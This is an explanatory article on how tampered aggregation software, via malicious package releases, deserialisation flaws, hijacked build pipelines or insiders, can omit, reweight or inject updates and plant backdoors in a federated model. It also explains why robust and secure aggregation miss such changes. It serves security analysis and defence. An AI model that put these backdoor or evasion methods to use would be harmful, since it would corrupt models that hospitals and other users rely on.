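# Compromised aggregation software in federated learning and the risk of a backdoored global model

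## How federated learning combines updates and what the server is trusted to do

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server combines these changes and sends the improved model back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photographs and typed text on them are useful training data but are often too private or too large to upload.

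The server combines client updates using ordinary software, which consists of an aggregation library, its dependencies and its configuration. Anyone who can alter that software can alter the shared model without controlling any client. They can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only a chosen input feature activates. McMahan and colleagues conceded that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". How much trust depends on what the server does in each round and how much of it the clients can see.

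*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are a few known institutions, typically between 2 and 100 hospitals, banks or companies, and each can take part in every round. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones and similar devices, up to ten billion of them, and each will probably contribute only once. A typical cross-device round uses 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice recognition were early cross-device products. The difference matters for oversight because hospitals in a consortium know each other and can compare what they received, while a phone that joins a single round has nothing to compare it with.

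### One training round

A round begins when the server selects clients. In the cross-device setting, it samples from phones that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Each selected client downloads the current global model and a training program from the server, then runs the program on its own data. The resulting change in the weights is the client's local update.

The clients send their local updates to the server, which is called the aggregator in this role. It may stop waiting for slow clients once enough others have reported. It then combines the updates it has received, uses them to update the global model and sends out the new version at the start of the next round. The model engineer monitors the process and decides when to end it.

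### FedAvg, worked for four hospitals

The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. For a single weight it reads:

w_new = w + Σ (n_k / n) · Δ_k

Here w is the weight's value before the round and w_new is its value afterwards. For each client k in the round, Δ_k is the client's local update and n_k is the number of training samples it used. Those clients used n samples in total, so n_k/n is client k's share of the data. Σ means that the aggregator adds up the terms for all the clients. A real model may have millions of weights, and the aggregator applies the same formula to each.

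Suppose four hospitals train a model together, and consider one weight.

| Hospital | Samples (n_k) | Local update (Δ_k) | Share (n_k/n) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +0.2 | 0.1 | +0.02 |
| B | 300 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| C | 400 | +0.3 | 0.4 | +0.12 |
| D | 200 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1.0 | **+0.11** |

If the weight stood at 0.50 before the round, all four hospitals should receive 0.61 after it.

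McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the clients' whole models rather than their updates. The two forms are equivalent because every client starts from the same w and the shares add up to 1. The common starting point also makes averaging work. In one experiment, they trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged the weights. The averaged model was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss (a measure of error) on the full training set than either of the two original models. FedAvg therefore relies on the server to send every client the same model, and a client acting alone cannot check that it did.

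A client also cannot check the server's arithmetic. Hospital B knows its own update of −0.1 and its 300 samples, and it can see that the weight rose by 0.11, but it cannot redo the sum without the other three updates.

Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) call FedAvg the most widely used aggregation algorithm in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found it on all 14 platforms they compared in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*.

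### What else the aggregation library does

The weighted sum is a small part of the code. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (Soudan, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) lists Flower, FedML, Substra and OpenFL as the most commonly used frameworks. In Flower, a server-side component called the strategy chooses the clients, writes instructions for each of them, aggregates what they return and evaluates the result. The strategy writes a separate message to each client, so it can send different clients different models. Flower's documentation presents this as a feature for customised training.

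By default, Flower's *FedAvg* class reads each client's weight in the average, n_k, from the "num-examples" entry in that client's reply, but the operator can choose another entry. NVIDIA's framework, NVFlare, also has a built-in weighted average, but the operator can replace it with a custom aggregator or exclude chosen variables from the aggregation. Other settings determine how many replies the server needs and how long it waits for more, and therefore which clients' updates are included.

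Many libraries then apply their own optimiser step. Plain FedAvg adds the average update to the global model unchanged. The FedAvgM, FedAdam and FedYogi rules in Flower's *strategy* module compute the step from the average and from numbers the server has kept from earlier rounds. The simplest, FedAvgM, uses momentum. The server keeps a running value v, replaces it each round with β·v plus the new average, and adds the result to the weight. If β is 0.9 and v was 0.05, the hospitals' average of +0.11 becomes a step of 0.045 + 0.11 = 0.155, so the new model depends partly on a number that no hospital sent in that round.

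Some deployments also add noise to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one participant. In the version Avent and colleagues describe, the server shrinks any update longer than a set length (clipping), aggregates the clipped updates and adds random Gaussian noise. An untampered result then differs slightly from the FedAvg value, so even someone who held all four hospital updates could not confirm it simply by recomputing it.

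Finally, the library saves checkpoints. By default, NVFlare stores the global model and the server's state after every round, and it can restore the state from that copy after an interruption. These checkpoints are then inputs to later training, so the clients rely on them too.

### Robust aggregation and secure aggregation

An average is easy to distort. If hospital A sent +100 instead of +0.2, the average would jump from +0.11 to +10.09, although A holds only a tenth of the data. Robust aggregation replaces or supplements the average with a rule that limits or excludes outlying updates. The median, or middle value, of the four honest updates is +0.10, and A's false +100 moves it only to +0.15. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum selects an update that lies close to many of the others. Similarity filters measure whether an update points in roughly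 the same direction as a reference, often by the cosine of the angle between them, and drop updates that score below a threshold. All these rules work only if honest clients outnumber dishonest ones by some margin. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also assume the server carries them out honestly.

Secure aggregation is a privacy protocol that lets the aggregator see only the sum of the updates. One common technique uses random masks that cancel when the updates are added. In the example, A would contribute 100 × 0.2 = 20 and B would contribute 300 × (−0.1) = −30. The two hospitals agree on a secret random number, say 57. A adds it and sends 77, while B subtracts it and sends −87. The server cannot read either contribution, but their sum is still −10. When every pair of hospitals does the same, the server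 learns the total of 110 and divides it by 1,000 samples to get the average of +0.11. Real protocols draw the masks from a very large range, so that a masked value reveals nothing, and they have extra steps for clients that drop out halfway. The protocol does not control what the server then does with the total.

Robust aggregation is hard to combine with secure aggregation because a robust rule has to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Cryptographic methods can compare the hidden values, but Lesaignoux and colleagues describe them as resource-intensive. Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 7 offer secure aggregation, and only 3 (IBM FL, FedScope and Flower) list a robust rule such as Krum as a security guarantee.

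### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is harder for users to notice than a general loss of accuracy, because the model still performs normally on ordinary inputs. It gives the attacker's chosen answer only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In a hospital model, the trigger might be a small mark in the corner of a scan, and the chosen answer might be "healthy".

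Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker chose. If a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 scans that show disease and the model labels 950 of them healthy, the rate is 95%. The tester should use only scans whose correct label differs from the attacker's, since a clean model would also label healthy scans healthy. Running the same test on a clean model gives a baseline, because it too will miss some cases of disease.

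How dangerous an attack is depends on more than its success rate at the end of training. Chen and colleagues re-ran published client-side attacks under more realistic conditions and found that many became unstable from round to round or reduced ordinary accuracy, which would reveal them. They argue that evaluations should report the success rate, its stability over time, and any loss of ordinary accuracy.

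### Malicious clients, curious servers and deviating aggregators

Lesaignoux and colleagues separate three threats that call for different defences. One is malicious clients, which send false updates to degrade the model or implant a backdoor. Robust aggregation is the main defence against them. Their influence is also limited because the server may not select them and honest updates dilute theirs. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks a tenth of the clients at random each round, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in all of five given consecutive rounds.

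An honest-but-curious server performs the agreed computation correctly, but its operator studies the incoming updates to learn about the clients' data. Avent and colleagues note that someone who knows the previous model and one client's update can sometimes infer a training example. Secure aggregation is designed for this case, in which the server still computes the global model correctly.

A deviating aggregator does not carry out the agreed computation. According to Lesaignoux and colleagues, it may omit, re-weight or replace updates, alter a filter's similarity scores or thresholds, or output a result that does not follow from the updates at all. *PRoVeFL* (2026) adds that it may send incorrect global models back to the clients. Sending different models to different clients while presenting them as the same is called equivocation, which *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) treats as a way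 to extract private information from differences in the replies. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) mentions servers that inject backdoors, but also servers that skip part of the work simply to save resources.

The aggregator takes part in every round, and honest clients' updates don't dilute any change it makes after averaging. Ordinary FedAvg gives clients no way to verify the parameters they receive. *No More Guessing* (2026), which studies an attack by a malicious server, assumes that clients apply these parameters without checking them.

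An aggregator can deviate even if its operator is honest, though most of this literature pictures a dishonest one. Avent and colleagues define the attacker at the server as anyone with root access (full administrative control), "either by design or by compromising the device". Even that definition is narrower than the problem, because the installed code determines what the server computes. An operator who installs a framework runs code that other people wrote, including all the packages it depends on. If someone has altered any of that code, upstream or on the machine, the operator is running a deviating aggregator without choosing to. A bug can also make the aggregator deviate. For example, a library that ignored the sample counts would weight the four hospitals equally and return +0.10 instead of +0.11, with no error message.

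The operator's monitoring may not help much in detecting a compromise. In Flower, the strategy that aggregates the updates also aggregates the evaluation results, so the accuracy figures the operator sees come from the component that may be compromised. Even if those figures are correct, they could look normal because a backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact.

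## How aggregation software gets compromised

An honest operator can end up running altered aggregation code in four ways. An attacker can publish a malicious version of a package that the operator installs, exploit a flaw in the server's software, or take over the pipeline that builds or deploys that software. An insider can also change the code or its settings directly. These routes differ in the kind of access they require and in how many servers they reach, from one to thousands.

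### A malicious release of a library or dependency

Operators usually install Python software from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. The installer also downloads the packages that the software depends on, and the packages that those depend on. An attacker can insert code through PyPI without access to any aggregator, but needs permission to publish under an established package name. Getting that permission usually means stealing a maintainer's password or access token (a string that programs use in place of a password).

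The malicious version then runs on every machine that installs and loads it, with the permissions of the program that loaded it. Python does not isolate packages in the same program from each other, so even a compromised plotting library on an aggregator could reach the model weights.

The 2026 package attack closest to federated learning was on PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. On 30 April an attacker published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of the package *lightning*, which has more than 11 million downloads a month according to Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*. The malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the package. OpenSSF's *Malicious code in lightning (PyPI)* (2026) records that it downloaded a legitimate JavaScript runtime and used it to run a credential stealer. The stealer searched files, process memory and cloud services, and tried to spread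 to other packages with the credentials it found. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* adds that the code tried to fetch and run a second program from the attacker's server.

Costa compared the malicious releases with version 2.6.1, the last clean one, to work out how the attacker had published them. For 2.6.1, the project's automated pipeline had built three related packages and uploaded them within five seconds of each other, and GitHub, which hosts the source code, had a matching release. The malicious versions had no GitHub release and no pipeline run. The attacker had uploaded only one of the three packages, from a machine with a different version of Python. Costa concludes that the attacker used valid publishing credentials outside the normal pipeline. The evidence does not show whether those credentials came from a leaked token, a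 hijacked account or a maintainer's computer. Lightning AI, which maintains the library, was still looking for the cause when it updated its advisory on 12 May.

The malicious part would not have been easy to find by reading through the changes. The attacker had started from the project's current development code, so 28 of the files that differed from 2.6.1 contained three months of genuine work. The attack consisted of two added files and short edits to two others.

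It is unclear how long the releases were available. Hopper (2026), writing the same day, reported that the security company Socket flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload. Costa says that PyPI quarantined them, which blocks further downloads, "within hours". Lightning AI's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) confirms the quarantine but gives no time for it. The accounts differ on the interval between the two releases, which Sonatype puts at 13 minutes and Costa at roughly an hour. Paganini's *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw infections on only "a small number of devices".

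Lightning AI's advisory lists the affected package as *pytorch-lightning*, but Costa found malicious versions only of *lightning*, so an operator who searched only for *pytorch-lightning* could have missed the infection. The project's GitHub page may also have been unreliable. When an outside researcher posted a warning there, an account with the project's branding closed it within about a minute. Costa thinks the attacker may have controlled that account too, though nobody has publicly confirmed this.

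Attackers used the same route against two other AI packages that year. One was LiteLLM, a library that lets an application call many companies' language models through one interface. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that on 24 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP uploaded two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that contained a credential stealer. A researcher raised the alarm after the code disrupted his computer. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff, says the packages were live for about 40 minutes.

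On 17 November an attacker published versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes code that ran whenever Python started, even if no program imported the package. The framework still worked normally. PyPI quarantined the first version, but the attacker still had publishing access and uploaded the second. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that both appeared within roughly half an hour.

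All of these releases stole credentials, and the analysts who examined them do not describe any change to how a model was trained or how a server combined updates. The incidents are therefore evidence that attackers can get code onto machine-learning systems, but not that anyone has used that access to backdoor a federated model.

Analysts might not catch altered aggregation code as quickly as they caught these attacks. A credential stealer has to collect secrets and send them to an outside server, and the Lightning release also carried an 11-megabyte file of deliberately unreadable code. A change to a weighted average would need none of this. Quarantine only stops new installations, so an aggregator that had already installed an altered library would keep using it until the operator noticed. A cross-device system that completes 10,000 rounds in ten days would run 1,000 rounds for each day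 of delay.

### A vulnerability that lets an outsider run code on the server

An attacker who finds a suitable flaw in the aggregator's software can exploit it over a network connection to the server, without publishing anything. Some flaws also require an account on the system. A successful attacker controls one server rather than thousands, but can choose which one.

Federated learning is particularly exposed to a flaw called unsafe deserialisation, because an aggregator has to accept data from other people's machines in every round. A hospital's computer holds an update as a structured object, such as a set of named arrays of numbers. The hospital's software converts this object into a sequence of bytes to send it (serialisation), and the aggregator rebuilds the object from those bytes (deserialisation).

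Some data formats allow a message to include instructions for rebuilding an object. In Python's Pickle format, these instructions can make the receiving program call a function. A malicious sender can therefore use what should be an update to run commands on the aggregator while it is still loading the message. Robust aggregation does not protect against this, because it compares updates only after the server has loaded them.

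On 28 April NVIDIA (2026) disclosed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-24186, in NVFlare (also called FLARE). It affects all versions before 2.7.2. An attacker who sends a malicious message encoded in FOBS, FLARE's serialisation format, may be able to run code on the machine that receives it. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The attack is simple, works over a network and requires no action by a victim, but the attacker first needs basic access to the system.

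NVIDIA's description does not specify whether the server, the clients or both are exposed. If the server is, a client could be well placed to attack it, since clients already have permission to send it messages. An attacker who compromised one hospital might then control the whole aggregation instead of just that hospital's update. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on 29 April, but classed the technical impact as "total".

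FLARE and vantage6, another federated learning system, had similar flaws in earlier years, both caused by the use of Pickle. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, records them in *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) and *vantage6's Pickle serialization is insecure* (2023).

| Flaw | Software | Affected versions | Severity (out of 10) | Access needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-34668 | NVIDIA FLARE | before 2.1.4 | 9.8 | none |
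| CVE-2023-23930 | vantage6 | before 4.0.0 | 5.5 | high |
| CVE-2026-24186 | NVIDIA FLARE | before 2.7.2 | 8.8 | low |

Much of the difference in severity comes from the access an attacker needs, shown in the last column. Anyone who could reach a FLARE server over the network could try to exploit the 2022 flaw, while an attacker on vantage6 already needed extensive rights. A project may have few published flaws only because few people have looked for them, so this table doesn't show that these two frameworks are less secure than others.

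Saved models can carry the same danger. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026) describes a flaw in PyTorch Lightning 2.6.0 and earlier, in which loading a malicious checkpoint runs the attacker's code. If an aggregator used the vulnerable loading function to restore its global model after an interruption, an attacker could take over the aggregator by replacing the saved file. The attacker would need access to the server's storage but would not need to send the server any messages.

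Other flaws help an attacker indirectly. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) lists two that NVIDIA disclosed alongside CVE-2026-24186. One could let a remote attacker gain higher privileges through FLARE's web dashboard, and the other could let an attacker read files on the system.

Once attackers can run code on the server, they can edit the installed aggregation library or change what it does in memory. If they change only the running program, the files on disk still match the official release, so an operator who compares the two will find nothing wrong.

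### A compromised build or deployment pipeline

Most operators install a package that an automated pipeline has built from the project's source code, signed and uploaded. An attacker who controls the pipeline can add malicious code during the build. To do this, the attacker must be able to change the pipeline's instructions and often needs a second person to approve the release. The malicious package then carries the project's genuine signature, while the public source code remains clean.

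This happened to LiteLLM on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company had introduced a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security checks after the March attack. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release.

The attacker got past these controls in several steps. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the company's own analysis:

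1. On 27 May someone committed a file containing the master key for an internal LiteLLM system to a public repository. The team noticed and flagged the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter that system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave access to all of the company's repositories.
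3. The attacker used this access to run pipeline jobs that collected secrets, and so obtained the tokens of two engineers.
4. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker now held enough tokens to do both.

IT-Administrator reports that the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection on the release code and change the pipeline's instructions. The pipeline then built the package from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. The attacker used one engineer's account to approve the release and another account to delete the pipeline's records, which left investigators with less evidence. The company says its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0.

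LiteLLM initially gave a different account, tracing the stolen tokens to log files on an exposed server (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). The company later said that parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete.

The official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub did not contain the malware, so an operator who reviewed it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong. The pipeline applied a valid signature to whatever it built, so checking the signature would not have helped either. The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Vanguard USA, citing the security company Wiz, reports about 49,000 downloads in that time. Like the other package attacks, this one stole credentials, but it also installed tools for running further code remotely. An attacker with such tools on an aggregator could decide later what to do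 with it.

The attacker also reached users who had not chosen the new version. LiteLLM distributes container images, which bundle a program with the software it needs to run, under labels such as "latest" and "main-stable". For more than two and a half hours, these labels pointed to the malicious build. Any server that fetched "latest" when it restarted during that time would have received the malicious build.

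An operator's own deployment pipeline has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a group of hospitals uses an automated system to install the aggregation library and its settings, whoever controls that system can alter both. The change would reach only one aggregator, but it would not appear on a public registry, where companies such as Socket look for malicious packages.

Stealing credentials is one way to get this access. As well as copying stored access tokens, the code in the Agent Framework releases tried to obtain new ones from cloud providers, although the security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that any provider issued them. Replacing stolen passwords may therefore not be enough to remove an attacker. Companies can also make mistakes when they replace credentials. TeamPCP attacked the security scanner Trivy five days before the March attack on LiteLLM. Aqua, which makes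 Trivy, said it had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach but had not cancelled all the old ones at the same time. Help Net Security reported that the attackers may have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

### An insider who changes code or configuration

An insider already has access that the other attackers have to obtain, such as permission to change the framework's source code, approve its releases or administer the aggregator. A developer of a widely used framework could affect every federation that installs the next version. An administrator can affect only their own server, but can edit its files without publishing a release.

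The outsider who attacked LiteLLM in October used insiders' tokens, so a dishonest employee with the same rights could do the same. Requiring two people to approve each release should stop an insider from acting alone, but it provides little protection if the owner can switch the rule off or if one person can obtain a colleague's token.

Changing the configuration may require even less access than changing the code. An administrator can normally adjust settings such as the weighting of updates or the waiting time for slow clients, and doing so leaves the reviewed library code unchanged. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, a study of language-model deployments, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) argue that organisations routinely verify model weights and programs but protect configuration files only weakly.

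In the four-hospital example, suppose that hospital B has a slow connection and an administrator shortens the waiting time so that its update always arrives too late. The aggregator then averages the other three correctly:

(100 × 0.2 + 400 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.0) / 700 = +0.20

The weight rises by 0.20 instead of 0.11, because B was the only hospital whose data pulled it down. B's patients no longer influence the model. An administrator might shorten the waiting time for a good reason, such as speeding up training, so no one could tell from the setting alone whether anyone intended to exclude B.

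## What altered aggregation code can do to the global model

An attacker with code inside the aggregator can interfere at any point from choosing clients to sending the new model. Under FedAvg, an unaltered aggregator moves each weight by Σ (n_k/n) · Δ_k, which came to +0.11 for the four hospitals. The table shows seven ways to change that step.

| Change | Step that the altered code computes | Four-hospital example | Result |
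|---|---|---|---|
| Omit an update | Σ (n_k/n′) · Δ_k over the remaining clients | Drop B | +0.20 |
| Reweight the updates | Σ a_k · Δ_k | Give each hospital a share of 0.25 | +0.10 |
| Replace an update | Σ (n_k/n) · Δ_k + (n_j/n) · (r − Δ_j) | Change D's update from 0.0 to +0.25 | +0.16 |
| Add a term | Σ (n_k/n) · Δ_k + δ | Add 0.05 | +0.16 |
| Skip the filter | Σ (n_k/n) · Δ_k over all clients, including any the filter would reject | Accept a false +100 from A | +10.09 |
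| Bias client selection | Σ (n_k/n′) · Δ_k over the clients the attacker prefers | Never invite B | +0.20 |
| Equivocate | Σ (n_k/n) · Δ_k + δ_k, with a separate δ_k for each recipient | Add 0.05 for D only | +0.16 for D, +0.11 for the others |

n′ is the number of samples held by the remaining clients, a_k is a share that the attacker picks, r is a false update that replaces client j's, and δ is an added amount. An honest step takes the weight from 0.50 to 0.61, while adding a δ of 0.05 takes it to 0.66. In the filter example, a working filter would reject A's +100 and average the other three updates to get +0.10.

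### Omitting and reweighting honest updates

The effect of an omission depends on the client's share of the data, p, and on how far its update lies from the average:

shift = p / (1 − p) · (average − omitted update)

Dropping B would raise the step by 0.3/0.7 × (0.11 + 0.10) = 0.09. Dropping A would lower it only to +0.10, but dropping C, the largest hospital, would lower it to about −0.02. In a cross-device round with 1,000 clients of equal size, p/(1 − p) is about 0.001, so the altered code would usually have to discard many updates to make a difference.

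Biased selection follows the same arithmetic but leaves less evidence. If the code never invites B, B never trains, so the server has no unused update for an investigator to find. A phone's owner would have even less reason to be suspicious, because most phones don't take part in most rounds.

With both methods, the step for each weight must lie between the lowest and highest honest updates, here −0.1 and +0.3, as long as the shares are positive and add up to 1. The limit is much tighter for a whole model because the same shares apply to millions of weights. With four hospitals, the attacker can freely choose only three shares per round, since the fourth has to bring the total to 1. Three choices are far too few to write a chosen hidden behaviour into the model in one round, unless a hospital has already sent an update that contains it.

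Code that breaks the rule about shares can even give B a negative share. If B's share is −0.3, the step becomes 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.12 = +0.17, and B's training pushes the model away from what fits B's patients.

### Bringing in numbers that no client sent

Replacing an update or adding a term removes the limit, because the attacker can choose δ to cancel the honest step and set the weight to any value. The two changes are algebraically equivalent. Replacing D's 0.0 with +0.25 adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, the same as adding 0.05 after averaging, so no one can tell from the result alone which change was made.

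The extra term can also come from the server's saved state. Under the FedAvgM rule, the aggregator carries a running value v from round to round. With v at 0.05, the hospitals' honest step was 0.155. If someone raises the stored v to 0.10, the step becomes 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.20, an excess of 0.045. The excess shrinks by a tenth each round. If the clients' updates stay the same, it eventually adds up to 0.45 across all rounds, nine times the original change to v.

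To plant a backdoor, an attacker must find values of δ for many weights that together produce the attacker's chosen answer on triggered inputs. A malicious client can find these values by training on its own data, but the server normally has no client data. *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) showed that server code can find them without it.

They used the backdoor for a benign purpose, as a watermark that would let the owner of a federated model prove that a stolen copy came from it. They generated images of random noise and stamped a different pattern on them for each class. After every aggregation, the server retrained the global model on these images until it gave the chosen labels often enough, or for at most 100 passes. In the formula, δ is the change this retraining makes to the weights.

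Tests of the watermarking method used 100 clients and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The method reduced test accuracy by 0.17% and increased computation by 3.2%, and the clients ran their normal software. It is the closest published parallel to a backdoor in aggregation code, but a watermark only has to work on artificial images. A backdoor that responds to a small mark on real hospital scans may need more realistic training examples.

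Altered code also has a more lasting effect if it changes the model in every round. Tekgul and colleagues explain that clients' training easily removes a watermark that the server inserts only once, before the first round. As a rough illustration, suppose that in each round honest training closes a tenth of the gap between a weight and the value that suits the clients' data. The effect of a single addition of 0.05 then shrinks below 0.01 within 16 rounds. If the code adds 0.05 in every round, the weight instead settles about 0.5 away from that value, where the clients' correction equals the addition.

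### Why server code has more power than a client

Hospital A holds a tenth of the data, so FedAvg multiplies its update by 0.1. To move the average by 0.05, A would have to shift its update by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, from +0.2 to +0.7. A phone with a thousandth of the data in its round would need a shift of 50.

Averaging over n clients divides each client's update by n, so malicious clients scale up what they send. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes a client enlarging either its whole update or only the malicious part. In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026), an honest client plants a short-lived backdoor in its own update to check that the server included it, and has to multiply this signal by a boosting factor to offset the same dilution.

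Scaling makes an attack easier to notice, because A's +0.7 would be more than twice the next largest update. A also has to choose its number without knowing what the other three hospitals will send. Altered server code can add 0.05 after the averaging, when the honest result is already known, and needs neither scaling nor a colluding hospital.

The size of the federation also matters less to an attacker who controls the server than to one who controls a client. Kairouz and colleagues observe in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant in a cross-device system but very influential in a cross-silo one. A term added by altered aggregation code has the same effect on the average in either setting.

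Skipping the filter, by contrast, does no harm unless some client sends a harmful update. Altered selection code can supply such clients. Kairouz and colleagues warn that an attacker in control of the server could favour devices that are already compromised, or simulate large numbers of fake ones. If 1% of a million phones were compromised, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 compromised phones, but altered selection code that could identify them could fill the whole round with them.

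### Why robust and secure aggregation do not prevent this

Robust aggregation compares the clients' updates with each other, so it can't limit what the code does to the result afterwards. Altered code could correctly compute the median of the four honest updates, +0.10, then add 5 and return +5.10. The *WAFFLE* retraining step also works with Krum, the median or a trimmed mean, because it runs after aggregation.

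The attacker can also change the rule itself, since it is part of the same library. Loosening the threshold lets false updates through, while tightening it rejects honest clients with unusual data. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume that no more than half of the clients are malicious, but if the only aggregator is compromised, there are no honest aggregators to outvote it.

Secure aggregation limits what the server can read but does not stop it from reporting a false result. According to *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which uses these protocols to answer statistical queries privately, the single-server versions typically guarantee confidentiality but not correctness when the server is malicious. *AHSecAgg and TSKG* (2023) acknowledges the same limitation in its own protocol. In the hospital example, the server can still add 0.05 to the true average.

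The protocol makes some changes harder. The server can't read one hospital's update to decide whether to keep it. If it discards B's message, B's masks no longer cancel and the total becomes meaningless. But a malicious server could falsely report that B had dropped out, which would start the protocol's procedure for missing clients. *AHSecAgg and TSKG* includes such forged dropouts in its threat model.

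Secure aggregation also hides evidence. If the server's records held four readable updates, an investigator could redo the calculation and look for the one the code had replaced. Masked records contain only numbers such as 77 and −87. If they were complete, the investigator could add them up to recover the true total, but could not examine any single hospital's contribution or rerun a filter on it.

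Equivocation can also defeat the privacy that secure aggregation is meant to provide. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can send some clients a model crafted so that their training produces an update of zero. If A, C and D received such models and B received the real one, the total would be B's contribution alone, −30.

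*Flamingo* (2023) describes a defence that adds no overhead. Each client mixes a hash of the model it received into the seed that generates its masks, so the masks of two clients with different models do not cancel. This defeats the attack on B, but it does not help when all four hospitals receive the same backdoored model, because their masks then cancel.

Pasquini and colleagues also warn that cryptographic checks on the sum are meaningless if only the server applies that sum to the model. The server could prove that the average was +0.11 and then send out a weight of 0.66 instead of 0.61. To prevent this, the clients have to calculate the new weight themselves.

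### Changes that could pass for an ordinary bug

Several of these changes resemble mistakes that developers already make. Shao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks*, classified 1,119 bugs from 17 frameworks, including Flower and NVFlare. In 48.6% of cases the software produced an unexpected result without crashing, and in 30.5% it crashed. Faulty program logic caused 37.4% of the bugs, and wrong or missing value assignments caused 28.4%. Developers fixed 118 of the bugs by correcting configuration files.

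Only 19 of the bugs involved model aggregation. The count includes only reported bugs, however, and a slightly wrong average produces no error message, so the true number may be higher. About two-thirds of all the bugs came from one framework, FATE, so the percentages are a less reliable guide to other frameworks.

A developer could easily cause equal weighting by accident, by reading the sample counts from the wrong entry or leaving them all at a default of 1. A lost connection or a short waiting time can explain a missing update. If the code also leaves B's samples in the total when B is missing, the result is 140/1,000 = +0.14 instead of +0.20, a different but equally ordinary error.

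A filter can fail because of one incorrect comparison. Shao and colleagues found only two bugs in anomaly detection, and both came from a wrong or missing condition, the kind of test that decides whether a program accepts or rejects something. Equivocation can even happen by accident, when the server sends some clients an outdated copy of the model.

A backdoor is harder to explain as a mistake, because the altered code has to load a prepared set of numbers or train the model on extra examples, and plain averaging requires neither. Only someone who examines the code and data that the server actually uses can see this. A hospital that receives a weight of 0.66 can't tell whether it came from a bug, an attacker or the other hospitals' patient data.

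### Loss of accuracy, bias against a group and backdoors

Kairouz and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which reduce a model's overall accuracy, from targeted or backdoor attacks, which alter its behaviour on a small share of inputs. An attacker can also make the model work badly for one group of people without adding any trigger.

| Change | Overall loss of accuracy | Bias against a group | Targeted backdoor |
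|---|---|---|---|
| Omit updates, bias selection or tighten the filter | Yes | Yes | Only if a client sends a backdoored update |
| Reweight the updates | Yes | Yes | Only if a client sends a backdoored update |
| Loosen or skip the filter | Only if a client sends harmful updates | Only if a client sends harmful updates | Only if a client sends a backdoored update |
| Replace an update or add a term | Yes | Yes | Yes |
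| Equivocate | Yes, for chosen clients | Yes, for chosen clients | Yes, for chosen clients |

Reducing accuracy takes the least skill, because adding almost any large random term will do it. It is also the easiest harm to notice, if someone other than the compromised aggregator measures accuracy.

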